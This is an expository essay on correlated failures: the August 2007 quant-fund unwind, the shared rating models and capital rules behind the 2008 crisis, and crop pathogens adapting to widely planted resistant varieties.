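Suppose a fund buys $100 million of shares that its model ranks as cheap and shorts $100 million of shares that it ranks as expensive. The fund is dollar-neutral because the two amounts are equal. If every share rises by 5%, it gains $5 million on the first group and loses $5 million on the second, so it makes money only when the cheap shares do better than the expensive ones. The fund is also market-neutral only if its two sides react equally to the market as a whole, which they won't if, for example, the shares it owns tend to swing more widely than the ones it has shorted.

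The difference in performance between the two groups is usually small, so funds magnify it with leverage. For a long/short fund, leverage is the value of the longs plus the shorts, divided by the fund's own capital, or equity. If the fund above has $25 million of equity, its $200 million of positions give it leverage of 8 to 1. A 1% loss on those positions is $2 million, or 8% of its equity.

### How one fund's sale harms another

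After a loss, a fund's leverage rises unless it sells. A fund with $25 million of equity and $200 million of shares, all long, has leverage of 8 to 1. If the shares fall by 1%, they are worth $198 million and the equity is $23 million, which raises the leverage to 8.6 to 1. To get back to 8 to 1, the fund can hold only $184 million of shares, so it must sell $14 million, or about 7% of its holdings. If a long/short fund starts with the same leverage, and its longs fall by 1% while its shorts rise by 1%, it must cut both sides by 8%.

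A fund may cut its positions because its own rules require it. It may also be forced to sell because its lenders demand more collateral and it has no spare cash. Either way, selling its longs lowers their prices and buying back its shorts raises theirs, which hurts every fund with similar positions.

The losses depend on how much the similar funds own between them. Suppose that when one fund sells 1% of its shares, their price falls by 0.01%. After an initial loss of 1%, the fund sells 7%, which lowers the price by only another 0.07%, and the selling soon stops. If ten such funds own the same shares and all sell 7%, the price falls by 0.7%, which makes each of them sell roughly another 5%, and so on. The initial loss of 1% grows to almost 3%, and each fund loses about a fifth of its equity. At leverage of 2 to 1, the same ten funds would lose only about 1.1% on their shares. The price effects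 are invented, but they show why similarity and leverage are more dangerous together than either is alone.

Funds that share a strategy can harm one another whatever the strategy is. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, imagine funds that buy every American share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. If several large funds did this and one had to close its positions quickly, the others would lose money, however well the strategy normally performed. This is a cascade, because one fund's trades harm the next, but the harm is greatest to the funds whose portfolios most resemble the first fund's.

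### From August 1 to August 13

The trouble seems to have started in mortgages. Two Bear Stearns credit funds collapsed in June 2007, and Sowood, another credit fund, lost more than half its value in July. In a second study with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) date the first burst of selling by quant funds to Wednesday, August 1. It began at about 10:45 a.m. and was over by 11:30.

A longer wave of selling began when the market opened on Monday, August 6, and lasted until about 1:00 p.m. Some selling continued on Tuesday, and the heaviest losses came on Wednesday and Thursday. Prices turned sharply in the funds' favor on Friday, August 10, and the recovery continued the following Monday.

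The *Wall Street Journal* reported that one of Highbridge's funds was down 18% for the month by August 8 and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% that week. Goldman's chief financial officer said the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily returns followed a bell curve, even one such move would be practically impossible. Khandani and Lo concluded that either extreme returns are far more common than the curve implies or volatility sometimes jumps.

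### The simulated contrarian strategy

Khandani and Lo couldn't see what the funds owned, so in their first study they simulated a simple strategy that a quant fund might have used. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. With N shares, its position in share i is

−(Rᵢ − R̄) / N,

where Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day and R̄ is the average return of all the shares.

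This contrarian strategy often buys from people in a hurry to sell, and it makes money when prices bounce back after the pressure has passed. It loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, as they may when a large fund takes several days to sell its portfolio. The strategy's losses can therefore help detect a mass sale even if no fund traded exactly this way.

| Day in August 2007 | S&P 500 index | Contrarian strategy, 2 to 1 leverage | Contrarian strategy, 8 to 1 leverage |
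|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.4% | +0.5% | +2.0% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.6% | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.4% | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 | −3.0% | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 | 0.0% | +5.9% | +23.7% |

A fund that kept its leverage at 8 to 1 all week would have lost about 5.5%. If it had halved its positions on Thursday night, it would have lost about 15%, because it would have missed half of Friday's rebound. Cutting risk was prudent for a fund that couldn't know when the selling would stop, but it made permanent some losses that the rebound would have reversed.

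The figure of almost 8 to 1 is an estimate of the leverage a fund would have needed by 2006 to earn as much as in 1998. The strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006 as more money competed for the same profits. The strategy also looked safer than it was, because funds that buy what has fallen and sell what has risen dampen price movements, and the lower volatility seemed to justify more leverage.

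Khandani and Lo also tested the strategy on data from August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the resulting turmoil ruined the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. The strategy showed little sign of stress. They suggest that by 2007 long/short funds had more money and leverage, and that more firms held both shares and credit investments, so losses on one could force them to sell the other.

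### Factor portfolios and 805 million trades

The second study tested portfolios built from five well-known measures, or factors. Three compare a company's share price with its book value, earnings or cash flow. The fourth, price momentum, is how much the share price has risen over the past year, excluding the latest month. The fifth, earnings momentum, measures how unusual the company's recent earnings growth is. For each factor, Khandani and Lo ranked the companies in the S&P 1500 index, bought the top tenth and shorted the bottom tenth.

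The three portfolios based on price comparisons had been losing value since early July. The two momentum portfolios held up until August 8 and 9, when they also fell sharply. By the close on August 13, all five were within 2% of their values on the morning of August 8.

Turnover suggests that funds were selling these portfolios, which falling prices alone don't show. If funds were selling, shares at the top and bottom of the rankings should have changed hands unusually often, and they did. In early August the rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in turnover between shares, whereas they had never explained as much as 5% before July.

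Khandani and Lo used records of about 805 million trades from July to September to date the selling more precisely. They simulated a faster contrarian strategy that bought the tenth of shares that had fallen most in the previous five minutes and shorted the tenth that had risen most. This is roughly what market makers do: they buy when others want to sell, sell when others want to buy, and profit from small price differences.

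The simulated market maker usually made money, but on August 6 it lost money across the whole set of shares for the first time in the sample. The losses were largest in shares at the extremes of the factor rankings, particularly those of financial companies. On August 8 it lost money in every group of shares examined, whether the shares were sorted by size, industry or factor.

These results also explain why the two studies give different start dates for the crisis. The daily strategy made a small profit on Monday, August 6, so the first study dated the losses from August 7. The second study's five-minute prices showed selling on Monday morning that was not visible in the daily returns.

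Khandani and Lo think that some market makers withdrew from August 8, after two days of losses. Many were hedge funds with no duty to keep trading. Trading in the factor portfolios, except for price momentum, was not much heavier on August 8 and 9 than earlier in the week, yet the losses were far larger, which suggests that fewer buyers were absorbing the sales. An investor who took the daily strategy's positions on August 8 and held them for five days would have earned 8.2% at 2 to 1 leverage. However, the amount by which each trade moved prices, which had been high for weeks, didn't jump again until August 10, two days after the supposed withdrawal.

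### How strong the evidence is

Khandani and Lo's "unwind hypothesis" is that one or more large funds sold their holdings and set off selling by the rest. The evidence for it comes entirely from simulations and market data. The funds' positions were not public, and Khandani and Lo warn readers in both studies to be skeptical. In 2007 they wrote that some of the professionals involved already knew what had happened. A year later they doubted that even those people had understood the wider situation.

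The rebound is hard to explain without something like an unwind. If investors had learned that the cheap shares were worth less, prices would not have recovered within days. In the study's published version, Khandani and Lo (2011) still attribute the losses to widespread selling and a sudden withdrawal by market makers.

Data on actual holdings add only a little. *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk* (2016) compared hedge funds' reported positions and found that their purchases overlapped unusually at the end of September 2007. That was almost two months after the crisis, so it doesn't show what the funds owned on August 6. *Crowded Trades and Tail Risk* (Brown, Howard and Lundblad, 2022) used hedge-fund holdings to measure how crowded each share was. It found that crowded and uncrowded shares earned quite different returns, a difference that traditional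 risk factors didn't account for. This supports the view that crowding is a general risk, but not any particular account of August 2007.

There are other explanations, some of which could be true alongside the unwind. *The Nature of Alpha* (2011) accepts that a crowded market ran short of buyers, but suggests that many funds also had a hidden exposure to volatility, so their strategies did badly when markets became turbulent. If so, part of the loss was a common-mode failure, in which turbulence hurt all of these funds directly.

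*Quant Bust 2020* (2020) argues that dollar-neutral funds are not truly market-neutral, citing their losses in the market collapse at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Exposure to the market can't explain how the 2007 losses began, because share prices were rising then, but a general fall in prices may have added to Thursday's losses.

Funds can also lose money together without crowding. *Misplaced Anxiety?*, a paper from Acadian, an asset manager that uses quantitative strategies, gives the example of early 2021, when small investors bid up "meme stocks". Many quant funds lost money because they were on the other side of that trade, not because one fund's exit had hurt the rest.

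### Copying, converging and selling together

Accounts of the crisis often fail to distinguish between three claims: that the funds copied one another, that they reached similar portfolios independently, and that something forced them to sell at the same time.

Khandani and Lo's two studies offer no evidence that funds copied one another's positions, which were closely guarded. Funds did imitate one another in a looser sense, by entering a profitable business, which they could do without knowing what their rivals owned. Acadian reports that years of high returns drew money into quant investing, and that total hedge-fund assets more than tripled between 2003 and mid-2007.

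It is more plausible that the funds arrived at similar positions independently. Funds that search the same historical data tend to find the same patterns, and many used the same commercial software to measure risk. Khandani and Lo reproduced the timing of the losses using strategies from published research, without seeing any fund's portfolio. This is good evidence that the funds held similar positions and that they could have reached them using public knowledge alone. It doesn't prove that they did, since copying would have affected prices in the same way. AI trading agents that learn from the same data could also converge independently.

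Acadian's experience suggests how hard it is for a quantitative fund to differ from its competitors. The company took one of its proprietary measures of whether a share is cheap and removed everything that a generic measure could explain. A simulated portfolio based on what remained still lost money on August 8 and 9, 2007.

Turnover, losses and the rebound together provide strong evidence that many funds sold at about the same time. It is less clear whether anything forced them to. The first seller may have been a firm that needed cash to cover losses on mortgages, or several managers may have separately decided to reduce their risk without realizing how many others owned the same shares. Once prices had moved, lenders' limits probably forced some funds to sell, while others chose to. Khandani and Lo call these later sales "unintentionally coordinated".

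Ten funds that chose to cut their risk would have moved prices as much as ten that had no choice. But the remedy depends on which of the three claims is true. Preventing funds from copying one another would do little if they arrive at similar portfolios independently. Lower leverage would help even if every portfolio were identical, because a fund with less debt has to sell less after a loss. Khandani and Lo doubt that funds would reduce leverage voluntarily, since each could earn more by keeping its leverage high while the others cut theirs.

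Acadian argues that worries about crowding in 2026 are overstated, partly because quant managers' returns differ from one another as much as they used to. It has an interest in saying so, and its comparison covers funds that don't short shares, whereas leveraged long/short funds were at the center of the 2007 crisis. It acknowledges that hedge-fund leverage reached a record high in 2025.

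## Shared risk models, ratings and rules in the crisis of 2008

The quant funds of August 2007 hurt one another because they owned similar shares. Institutions that own different assets can still fail together if they all judge risk by the same method. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks, insurers and other investors relied heavily on three rating agencies to judge which securities were safe. The agencies used similar models, and regulators wrote the ratings into their rules. When American house prices fell, thousands of supposedly safe securities lost value together.

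### How risky loans became safe securities

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The best rating is AAA, and anything from BBB− upward counts as investment grade. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces estimates by the agency Fitch, based on past corporate bonds, that about 0.02% of AAA bonds and 0.75% of BBB− bonds default in a typical year.

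Few companies are safe enough for an AAA rating, but banks found a way to make AAA securities out of much riskier loans. Suppose a bank makes 100 one-year loans of equal size. In an average year, 5% of such borrowers default and repay nothing. The bank pools the loans and sells the right to the repayments in slices called tranches. The junior tranche absorbs the first 15 defaults, so the senior tranche loses money only if more than 15 borrowers default.

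If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 4 in 100,000, well within Fitch's range for AAA. Now suppose that one year in twenty is bad, and that 24% of borrowers default in a bad year and 4% in an ordinary one. The average default rate is still 5%. But the senior tranche almost always loses money in a bad year, so its chance of a loss is about 5%, more than a thousand times higher. The tranche is then about as likely to lose something as any single loan in the pool, although it would typically lose only a tenth of its value.

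The correlation between any two loans in this example is only 0.04, so the 100 loans still count as about 20 independent ones. A lender could easily consider that diverse enough and miss the danger. Ten years of records have a 60% chance of containing no bad year. In that case, the lender would see a default rate of around 4%, find no sign of a shared cause, and estimate the senior tranche's chance of a loss at about one in 400,000.

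### The Gaussian copula

To rate a tranche, an agency needs to estimate how likely many loans are to default together. A copula is a formula that combines the default chances of individual loans into a joint probability. Coval and colleagues report that Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) all used versions of the same copula method in their rating software.

The most popular version, the Gaussian copula, gives each loan i a hidden score drawn from a bell curve. In its simplest form, the score is

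Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1−ρ) × Zᵢ,

where M is the state of the economy, which is the same for every loan, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both come from standard bell curves. A loan with a 5% chance of default defaults if its score is below −1.645, because 5% of scores fall below that point. The number ρ sets how much the economy matters. At zero the loans are independent, and at one they all default together or not at all.

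The risk of the senior tranche in the example depends heavily on ρ. The average default rate is 5% in every row below. The last column gives the rating whose yearly default rate, in Fitch's estimates, is closest to the tranche's.

| Assumption about defaults | Senior tranche's chance of a loss | Closest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 0.004% | AAA |
| Copula with ρ = 0.1 | 2.5% | B+ |
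| Copula with ρ = 0.3 | 8% | CCC |
| 4% in ordinary years, 24% one year in twenty | 5% | B− |

With a modest value of ρ, the copula would have put this tranche far below investment grade, so using it didn't force anyone to underestimate the risk. But somebody had to choose the value, and large-scale lending to subprime borrowers (those with poor credit) was too new for the records to show how such loans behaved in a bad year.

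### Simulated ratings and actual downgrades

The senior tranche in the example had less protection than many real ones. Coval and colleagues simulated pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years. They assumed that investors recover half the money after a default, and set the correlation at 0.20. Their senior tranche lost money only if the pool's losses exceeded 12%, which required more than 24 bonds to default. It earned an AAA rating, and doubling the chance of default to 10% reduced its expected payoff by only 0.01%.

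The weak point was a second round of slicing. Each simulated pool had a middle, or mezzanine, tranche with the lowest investment-grade rating. Coval and colleagues combined these tranches from 40 pools and divided the new pool into tranches as well. The new pool's mezzanine tranche also earned AAA, but raising the default rate of the original bonds from 5% to 7.5% cut its rating to BBB−. At 10%, it lost half its expected payoff.

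If two bonds each have an independent 10% chance of default, a junior tranche that fails when either one defaults has a 19% chance of failing. If that tranche is combined with an identical one from another pair of bonds, a new senior tranche that fails only when both junior tranches fail has a 3.6% chance of failing, provided the two pairs are independent. If the junior tranches always failed together, the new senior tranche would have a 19% chance of failing, the same as each junior tranche.

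Securities made this way from bonds, loans or other tranches are called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). By value, the share of CDOs made from other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006. Many contained tranches of subprime mortgage pools. Investors expected good loans in some parts of the country to offset losses in others. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, borrowers instead defaulted in large numbers across the country.

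On a call in March 2007, Fitch said that its model for subprime securities assumed house prices would keep rising slowly, as they had for 50 years. An analyst from an investment firm asked what would happen if prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period. Fitch replied that the model would "break down completely" and that the damage might reach tranches rated AA or AAA.

In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer debt, including 14% of those that had started at AAA. Of 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 ended up below investment grade. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) counts 36,346 tranches across all structured securities that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them rated AAA.

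A downgrade reflects a change of opinion rather than a loss, and an agency under criticism may downgrade too far. The simulation also suggests that the senior tranches of ordinary pools could lose their ratings and still pay nearly everything they owed. But market prices confirmed that the riskier tranches were in deep trouble. An index of BBB-rated subprime securities issued in early 2007 fell from above 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. A CDO built from such securities had almost no chance of surviving.

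### Capital rules and risk limits

Investors might have trusted the ratings less if regulators hadn't relied on them too. Banks must fund part of their assets with capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose any. Under the international Basel rules, AAA securities needed only half as much capital as other investment-grade securities. If a bank needs $2 of capital per $100 of AAA securities and $4 per $100 of the others, it can use $1 billion of capital to hold $50 billion of AAA securities or $25 billion of the others. Banks therefore had a reason to prefer an AAA tranche even if it paid barely more than an AAA corporate bond.

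These rules gave banks in different countries the same reason to buy the same kind of security. They also exposed the banks to any later change in the ratings. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. The US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* concluded that this set off sales of assets that had lost investment-grade status. Some institutions had to sell because federal rules limited them to investment-grade securities.

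Regulators also spread a common way of measuring trading risk, called value at risk (VaR). If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% confidence is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. VaR doesn't measure how large the losses on those days could be. The bank estimates VaR from its current positions, how much prices have moved in the past, and how closely they have moved together.

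*Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (Jorion, 2007) describes how the Basel rules encouraged the use of value at risk (VaR). From January 1998 a bank could base the capital for its trading on its own VaR model, which usually meant holding less capital than under the standard method. The model had to estimate losses over ten trading days at 99% confidence from at least a year of data. The bank also had to use the same forecast to manage its business, so its managers adopted the regulator's settings. In a sample of banks and securities firms, the share that reported VaR rose from 5% in 1993 to 98% in 2001.

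A VaR limit can turn a rise in volatility into a wave of selling. Suppose a bank must keep its one-day VaR at or below $10 million. If the price of its holding typically moves by 1% a day, the bell curve gives a VaR of 2.33% of the holding, so the bank can own about $430 million. If typical daily moves double to 2%, it can own only half that. The bank may have to sell before it has lost any money, unlike the leveraged funds of August 2007. If many banks have the same limits and similar holdings, their sales make prices more volatile, which raises everyone's VaR again.

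Eight years before the crisis, Persaud (2000) warned of this in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge*. He later argued that spreading "best practice" was a flawed approach to regulation, because even the best banks invest too little in the stability of the whole system. GlobalCapital's *The Impact Of Risk Management On The Recent Market Volatility* suggests that shared value-at-risk limits may have worsened a sell-off in Japanese bonds.

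Jorion tested whether VaR limits make banks sell the same assets and found little support for the idea. Banks would first have to own the same assets, and their trading revenues should then rise and fall together. Among 11 large US banks from 1995 to 2003, the average correlation between trading revenues was only 0.163. Changes in the capital they needed for trading risk had an average correlation of about zero.

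This is good evidence against herding by the typical bank, but it is less reassuring about the system as a whole. By the effective-number formula, 11 banks with a correlation of 0.163 are equivalent to about four independent ones. The two largest trading operations, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, had a correlation of 0.709 and held 69% of the group's trading assets. The data also end well before the crisis. By contrast, a study summarized by the CFA Institute (2013) found destabilizing herding among sellers, mostly in the shares of large companies. The study interpreted this herding as mainly unintentional and attributed it partly to all major investment banks' use of VaR models based on historical data.

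### Safer banks that resemble one another

Diversification can make banks alike even without shared models or rules. If every bank follows the standard advice to spread its money across many kinds of assets, they all end up with much the same portfolio. Wagner shows in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* that this lowers each bank's chance of failing but makes it more likely that banks fail together.

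*Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) gives a simple model. There are N banks and N unrelated assets, and each asset has a small probability ε of falling far enough to ruin a bank that owns nothing else. If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, each fails with probability ε, and all of them fail together with probability εᴺ. If every bank instead owns an equal share of every asset, they are identical, and they all fail with probability

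Nᴺ × εᴺ / N!,

where N! means N × (N−1) × … × 1.

With two banks and ε at 1%, the specialized banks each fail one time in 100, and both fail one time in 10,000. The diversified banks fail only one time in 5,000, but always together. Diversification therefore doubles the chance of losing both banks but cuts the chance of losing at least one from about 2% to 0.02%. It is worse overall only if losing both banks does about 200 times as much harm as losing one.

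The model alone is a weak argument against diversification, but the argument is stronger if the assets share a cause of failure. A bank that buys mortgages from every state gains little protection from a national fall in house prices, yet it still comes to resemble its competitors. Wagner also finds that full diversification is no longer desirable when a systemic crisis adds costs of its own, and that the best degree of diversification may then be very low.

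Haldane and May drew on a model that Beale and colleagues published in 2011. Its main result is that the safest portfolio for each bank may not be the best one for the system, because the damage to the economy tends to grow faster than the number of banks that fail. A regulator may therefore have to ask banks to hold different portfolios, even though this makes some of them less safe. This conflict is milder when there are many unrelated assets, since two banks can then both diversify without owning the same ones.

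Haldane and May say that banks became more alike before 2008. Banks relied increasingly on borrowing from other financial firms instead of on deposits, bought similar structured securities, and managed the risk with the same VaR models. But Haldane and May call their evidence that this similarity did harm tentative. It consists mainly of a comparison between the five largest banks, which were in trouble, and the five largest hedge funds, which were in much less trouble. The two groups also differ in many other ways.

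Liu, Norden and Spargoli (2017) tested this more directly by measuring how unusual each bank's activities were. Banks with more unusual activities before the crisis did better during it, after allowing for size, diversification and other characteristics. However, the banks most likely to need a bailout were the moderately unusual ones, whereas a simple theory in which similarity causes failure would predict the most typical ones.

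### Leverage, panic, incentives and fraud

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission instead emphasized the housing bubble, whose collapse it called the spark of the crisis. It blamed the bubble on low interest rates, easy credit, scant regulation and toxic mortgages. Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, as lenders made more loans with little or no proof of income. Some borrowers and brokers lied on applications. Even with perfect models, someone would have lost a lot of money on these loans.

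Leverage and short-term borrowing also help explain how mortgage losses became a banking crisis. Haldane and May report that banks' capital had been shrinking relative to their assets for at least 150 years in Britain and the United States, so a smaller loss could ruin them. Banks also stopped lending to one another. When one bank calls in its loans, the borrowers need cash and may call in theirs. Haldane and May write that many people consider this the most important feature of the crisis. This cascade could harm a bank that had never owned a CDO or used a copula.

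Rating agencies also had an incentive to please the companies that issued the securities, because those companies paid for the ratings. In 2006 structured products brought in 44% of Moody's revenue. In April 2007 an analyst at one agency complained that its model missed half the risk in a deal, and that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The Senate report lists bad models, the drive for market share and pressure from investment banks among the causes of inaccurate ratings.

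Emails like this count against the idea that everybody made the same honest mistake, since some analysts knew the model was wrong. But bad incentives and a shared method could both have contributed to the crisis. The agencies' incentives help explain why they didn't fix the ratings, and investors' and regulators' reliance on those ratings explains why the errors affected so many institutions at once.

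The banks' losses suggest that many of them believed the ratings. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS were among the biggest arrangers of CDOs and also among the biggest losers. A firm that knew it was making worthless securities would have tried to sell them all. This evidence is not conclusive, because some of the CDOs the banks held were unsold inventory, and executives who earned bonuses on volume could profit even if their firms later lost money.

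### Evidence that could separate the causes

Researchers could study the causes of the 2008 crisis by comparing institutions that differed in one respect. If shared ratings were a major cause, banks that did their own analysis should have lost less than banks that relied on the rating agencies but had similar leverage and funding. If short-term funding mattered more, banks with the same securities should have fared worse the sooner their lenders could demand repayment.

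Poor lending should hurt every security backed by the same mortgages, while errors about correlation should do the most extra damage to securities that had been sliced twice, such as CDOs. Comparing losses on CDOs with losses on the underlying mortgage pools would help show how much the slicing and its ratings added to the harm from bad loans.

Ratings that differ between agencies can help separate honest error from bad incentives. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that CDO tranches rated by only one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to be downgraded. This suggests that some issuers shopped around for the most generous agency. If all the agencies had made the same mistake, the number of ratings should have made little difference. But issuers may have sought fewer ratings for securities that were riskier to begin with, so the result doesn't prove that shopping caused the errors.

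None of these comparisons would fully separate the effects of each cause, because the causes affected one another. AAA ratings lowered the amount of capital banks had to hold, which allowed more leverage. A study that compares only banks with equal leverage would therefore leave out part of the harm the ratings caused.

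## Pathogens and attackers that adapt to the commonest target

An adaptive exploiter is a pathogen or attacker that changes, by selection or by design, to use the weakness that benefits it most. It gains more from a weakness that many targets share than from a rare one. When farmers or companies all adopt the same thing, they may therefore raise the chance of an attack as well as the number of targets one attack can harm. Frost doesn't adapt, so it is no more likely on a street where every boiler has a narrow drainpipe.

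Adaptation to the most common target affects the average loss, whereas a random shared cause does not. Suppose that attackers find one serious flaw a year and divide their search among competing products in proportion to market share. The flaw exposes every customer if one product has the whole market, but only a tenth of them if ten products have equal shares. In general, the average share of customers exposed is the sum of the squared market shares, known as the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index. This calculation assumes that no two products share a flaw and that unpopular products are as hard to break as popular ones.

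### How selection favors the commonest host

*Specific Resistance of Barley to Powdery Mildew, Its Use and Beyond* describes how the fungus that causes this leaf disease overcomes resistant varieties through natural selection. When breeders introduce a new resistance gene, it usually works against almost the whole fungal population. But that population is large, so mutants that can overcome the gene arise often, and others blow in from elsewhere. Only these strains can multiply in fields of the resistant variety, so their share of the population grows until the resistance fails.

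A simple model shows why the area planted matters. Suppose the ordinary strain of a fungus can infect only an old variety. A rare virulent strain can infect both the old variety and a new, resistant one, but it produces 10% fewer spores. If the new variety covers a fraction m of the land and spores land at random, the ratio of virulent to ordinary strains changes in each generation by a factor of

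0.9 / (1 − m).

| Share of land under the new variety | Change in the ratio per generation | Generations for the virulent strain to go from one in a million to a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | × 0.95 | Never |
| 20% | × 1.125 | 118 |
| 50% | × 1.8 | 24 |
| 90% | × 9 | 7 |

For a fungus that produces a new generation every ten days, like the corn blight, the time falls from eight months to ten weeks over the last two steps of the table. The new variety is safe from this strain when planted on less than 10% of the land, because the strain's extra hosts don't make up for its lost spores.

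That safe level depends on how much virulence reduces the fungus's fitness. *Pathogen Populations Evolve to Greater Race Complexity in Agricultural Systems* found that this penalty seems to be low in another barley fungus, *Rhynchosporium secalis*. If the penalty in the model were 1% instead of 10%, planting the variety on just 2% of the land would favor the virulent strain. The ratio of virulent to ordinary strains would then take 69 generations to halve after the variety was withdrawn, so breeders can't count on a defeated resistance gene working again after a few years out of use.

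Pathogens also differ in how fast they can adapt. *Effectiveness of Rlm7 resistance against Leptosphaeria maculans (phoma stem canker)* notes that those with airborne spores and sexual reproduction pose the greatest danger, because they spread new strains widely and combine genes from different parents.

### Boom and bust

Plant breeders describe a boom-and-bust cycle in which farmers adopt a resistant variety, the pathogen adapts, and the variety becomes susceptible, so breeders have to find another resistance gene. In oats, single-gene resistance to crown rust usually lasts only three to seven years, according to *Discovery and Chromosomal Location a Highly Effective Oat Crown Rust Resistance Gene*.

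Many resistance genes come from wild relatives of crops. *Effect of hosts on competition among clones* points out that these genes had coexisted with pathogens in the wild for thousands or millions of years, yet usually stop being useful within ten years of their introduction into crops. This fits the selection argument, but the comparison is imperfect because a gene can persist in a wild population without protecting every plant that has it, while a farmer wants it to protect the whole field.

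*Breeding oat for resistance to the crown rust pathogen Puccinia coronata* (Park, Boshoff and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have identified resistance to crown rust at 92 places in the oat genome. For most of these, strains that can overcome the resistance already exist. The record in wheat and barley is similar. Of 19 rust-resistance genes of one common type that researchers have isolated from these crops, only *Sr26* has been widely used and remained effective. Australian breeders have put it into more than 30 wheat varieties since 1969. Farmers may never have grown some of the other 18 widely, so not all of them necessarily failed.

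Genetic data can show some of this adaptation. Wheat with the resistance gene *Stb6* can detect a particular protein made by the fungus *Zymoseptoria tritici*, so a strain with an altered protein may escape detection. *Diversification, loss, and virulence gains of the major effector AvrStb6* (Sampaio, Tralamazza and colleagues, 2025) reports 59 versions of the protein in 1,035 samples of the fungus from around the world. The protein had diversified most in Europe, where breeders had used *Stb6* heavily. The researchers also inferred from DNA that virulence rose markedly as the fungus spread to Europe and then to other continents, but they did not test all the samples on plants. The fungus's long migration also makes it hard to isolate the effect of *Stb6*, though the pattern is what one would expect if a common resistance gene had favored strains that escape it.

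Barley is an important counterexample. Dreiseitl (2024), in *Mlo-Mediated Broad-Spectrum and Durable Resistance against Powdery Mildews*, reports that companies released the first barley varieties with a type of mildew resistance called Mlo between 1979 and 1986. *Major Genes for Powdery Mildew Resistance in Research and Breeding of Barley* reports that almost 96% of the spring barley varieties registered in the Czech Republic in 2021–2023 had Mlo resistance. Mlo has remained effective even though, by the selection argument, such a common trait should favor mildew strains that can overcome it. There is some experimental evidence of strains that can partly do so.

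Mlo probably lasts because, unlike most single-gene resistance, it doesn't depend on recognizing a particular protein of the fungus, so the fungus can't escape it by changing that protein. A pathogen gains more by overcoming a common type of resistance, but mutation may not be able to produce a way to do so. It is therefore risky to infer from a trait's popularity alone that it will fail.

Growing a mixture doesn't end the selection either. If farmers plant varieties with different resistance genes side by side, a strain that can overcome all of them, which plant pathologists call a super-race, has an advantage over more specialized strains. This worry is more serious because virulence reduces the fitness of *Rhynchosporium secalis* only slightly. But *Super-races are not likely to dominate a fungal population*, a simulation study of mixtures in long-lived crops, concludes that a super-race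 would probably not take over within the lifetime of a plantation. A mixture can therefore be useful even if it eventually fails.

### Victoria blight and the resistance gene that let a disease in

Breeders can also create a shared weakness while trying to remove one. In the 1940s, American farmers widely planted oats descended from a variety called Victoria, which had a gene, *Pc-2*, for resistance to crown rust. Another fungus, a relative of the one behind the corn blight, then caused widespread destruction of these oats in 20 states, in a disease that became known as Victoria blight (Condon, Leng and colleagues, 2013, *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*).

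Crown rust needs living plant cells, so a resistant plant can stop it by killing its own cells around the infection. The blight fungus feeds on dead tissue. Its toxin, victorin, triggers this cell death in oats with *Pc-2*, so a defense against rust provides food for the blight. Geneticists presume that the same gene confers both rust resistance and blight susceptibility, but *A chromosome-level, fully phased genome assembly of the oat crown rust fungus* still calls the relationship between the two traits a puzzling question.

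If the same gene causes both the rust resistance and the weakness to blight, breeders couldn't have kept this form of resistance and removed the weakness. Corn breeders faced a similar problem with Texas cytoplasm, where one gene caused both the male sterility and the susceptibility to race T. But the sterility was a convenience for seed companies, while *Pc-2* protected the plant itself. Even thorough testing of the new oats against crown rust would have revealed nothing about the blight.

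The blight fungus may already have been making its toxin, victorin, before farmers planted Victoria oats, but too rarely for anyone to notice. Once farmers planted large areas of these oats, which the toxin could harm, selection could have multiplied the existing strain without the fungus having to evolve a new toxin in response.

### Where tropical race 4 came from

The Cavendish banana, which replaced Gros Michel, resisted race 1, the form of Fusarium wilt that had ruined the earlier plantations. Then a different form, tropical race 4 (TR4), began killing it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accessory genes in tropical race 4 contributed to the recent resurgence*, compared the genomes of 35 strains and found that all the race 4 strains, including TR4, shared an origin distinct from that of race 1, so TR4 was not race 1 adapted to a new host. When they infected Cavendish plants, race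 1 caused few symptoms (0.15 on their disease index), while TR4 made the plants very sick (3.2).

*Pest categorisation of Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Tropical Race 4* (Bragard, Baptista and colleagues, 2022) dates the first sighting of TR4 to 1967, in Taiwan. Plant pathologists recognized its importance only in the 1990s, after isolating it from sick Cavendish plants in Indonesia and Malaysia. Ma and colleagues date the first report from Taiwan to 1989 and consider Indonesia and Malaysia the likely place of origin. TR4 reached Mozambique in 2013, Colombia in 2019 and Peru in 2021.

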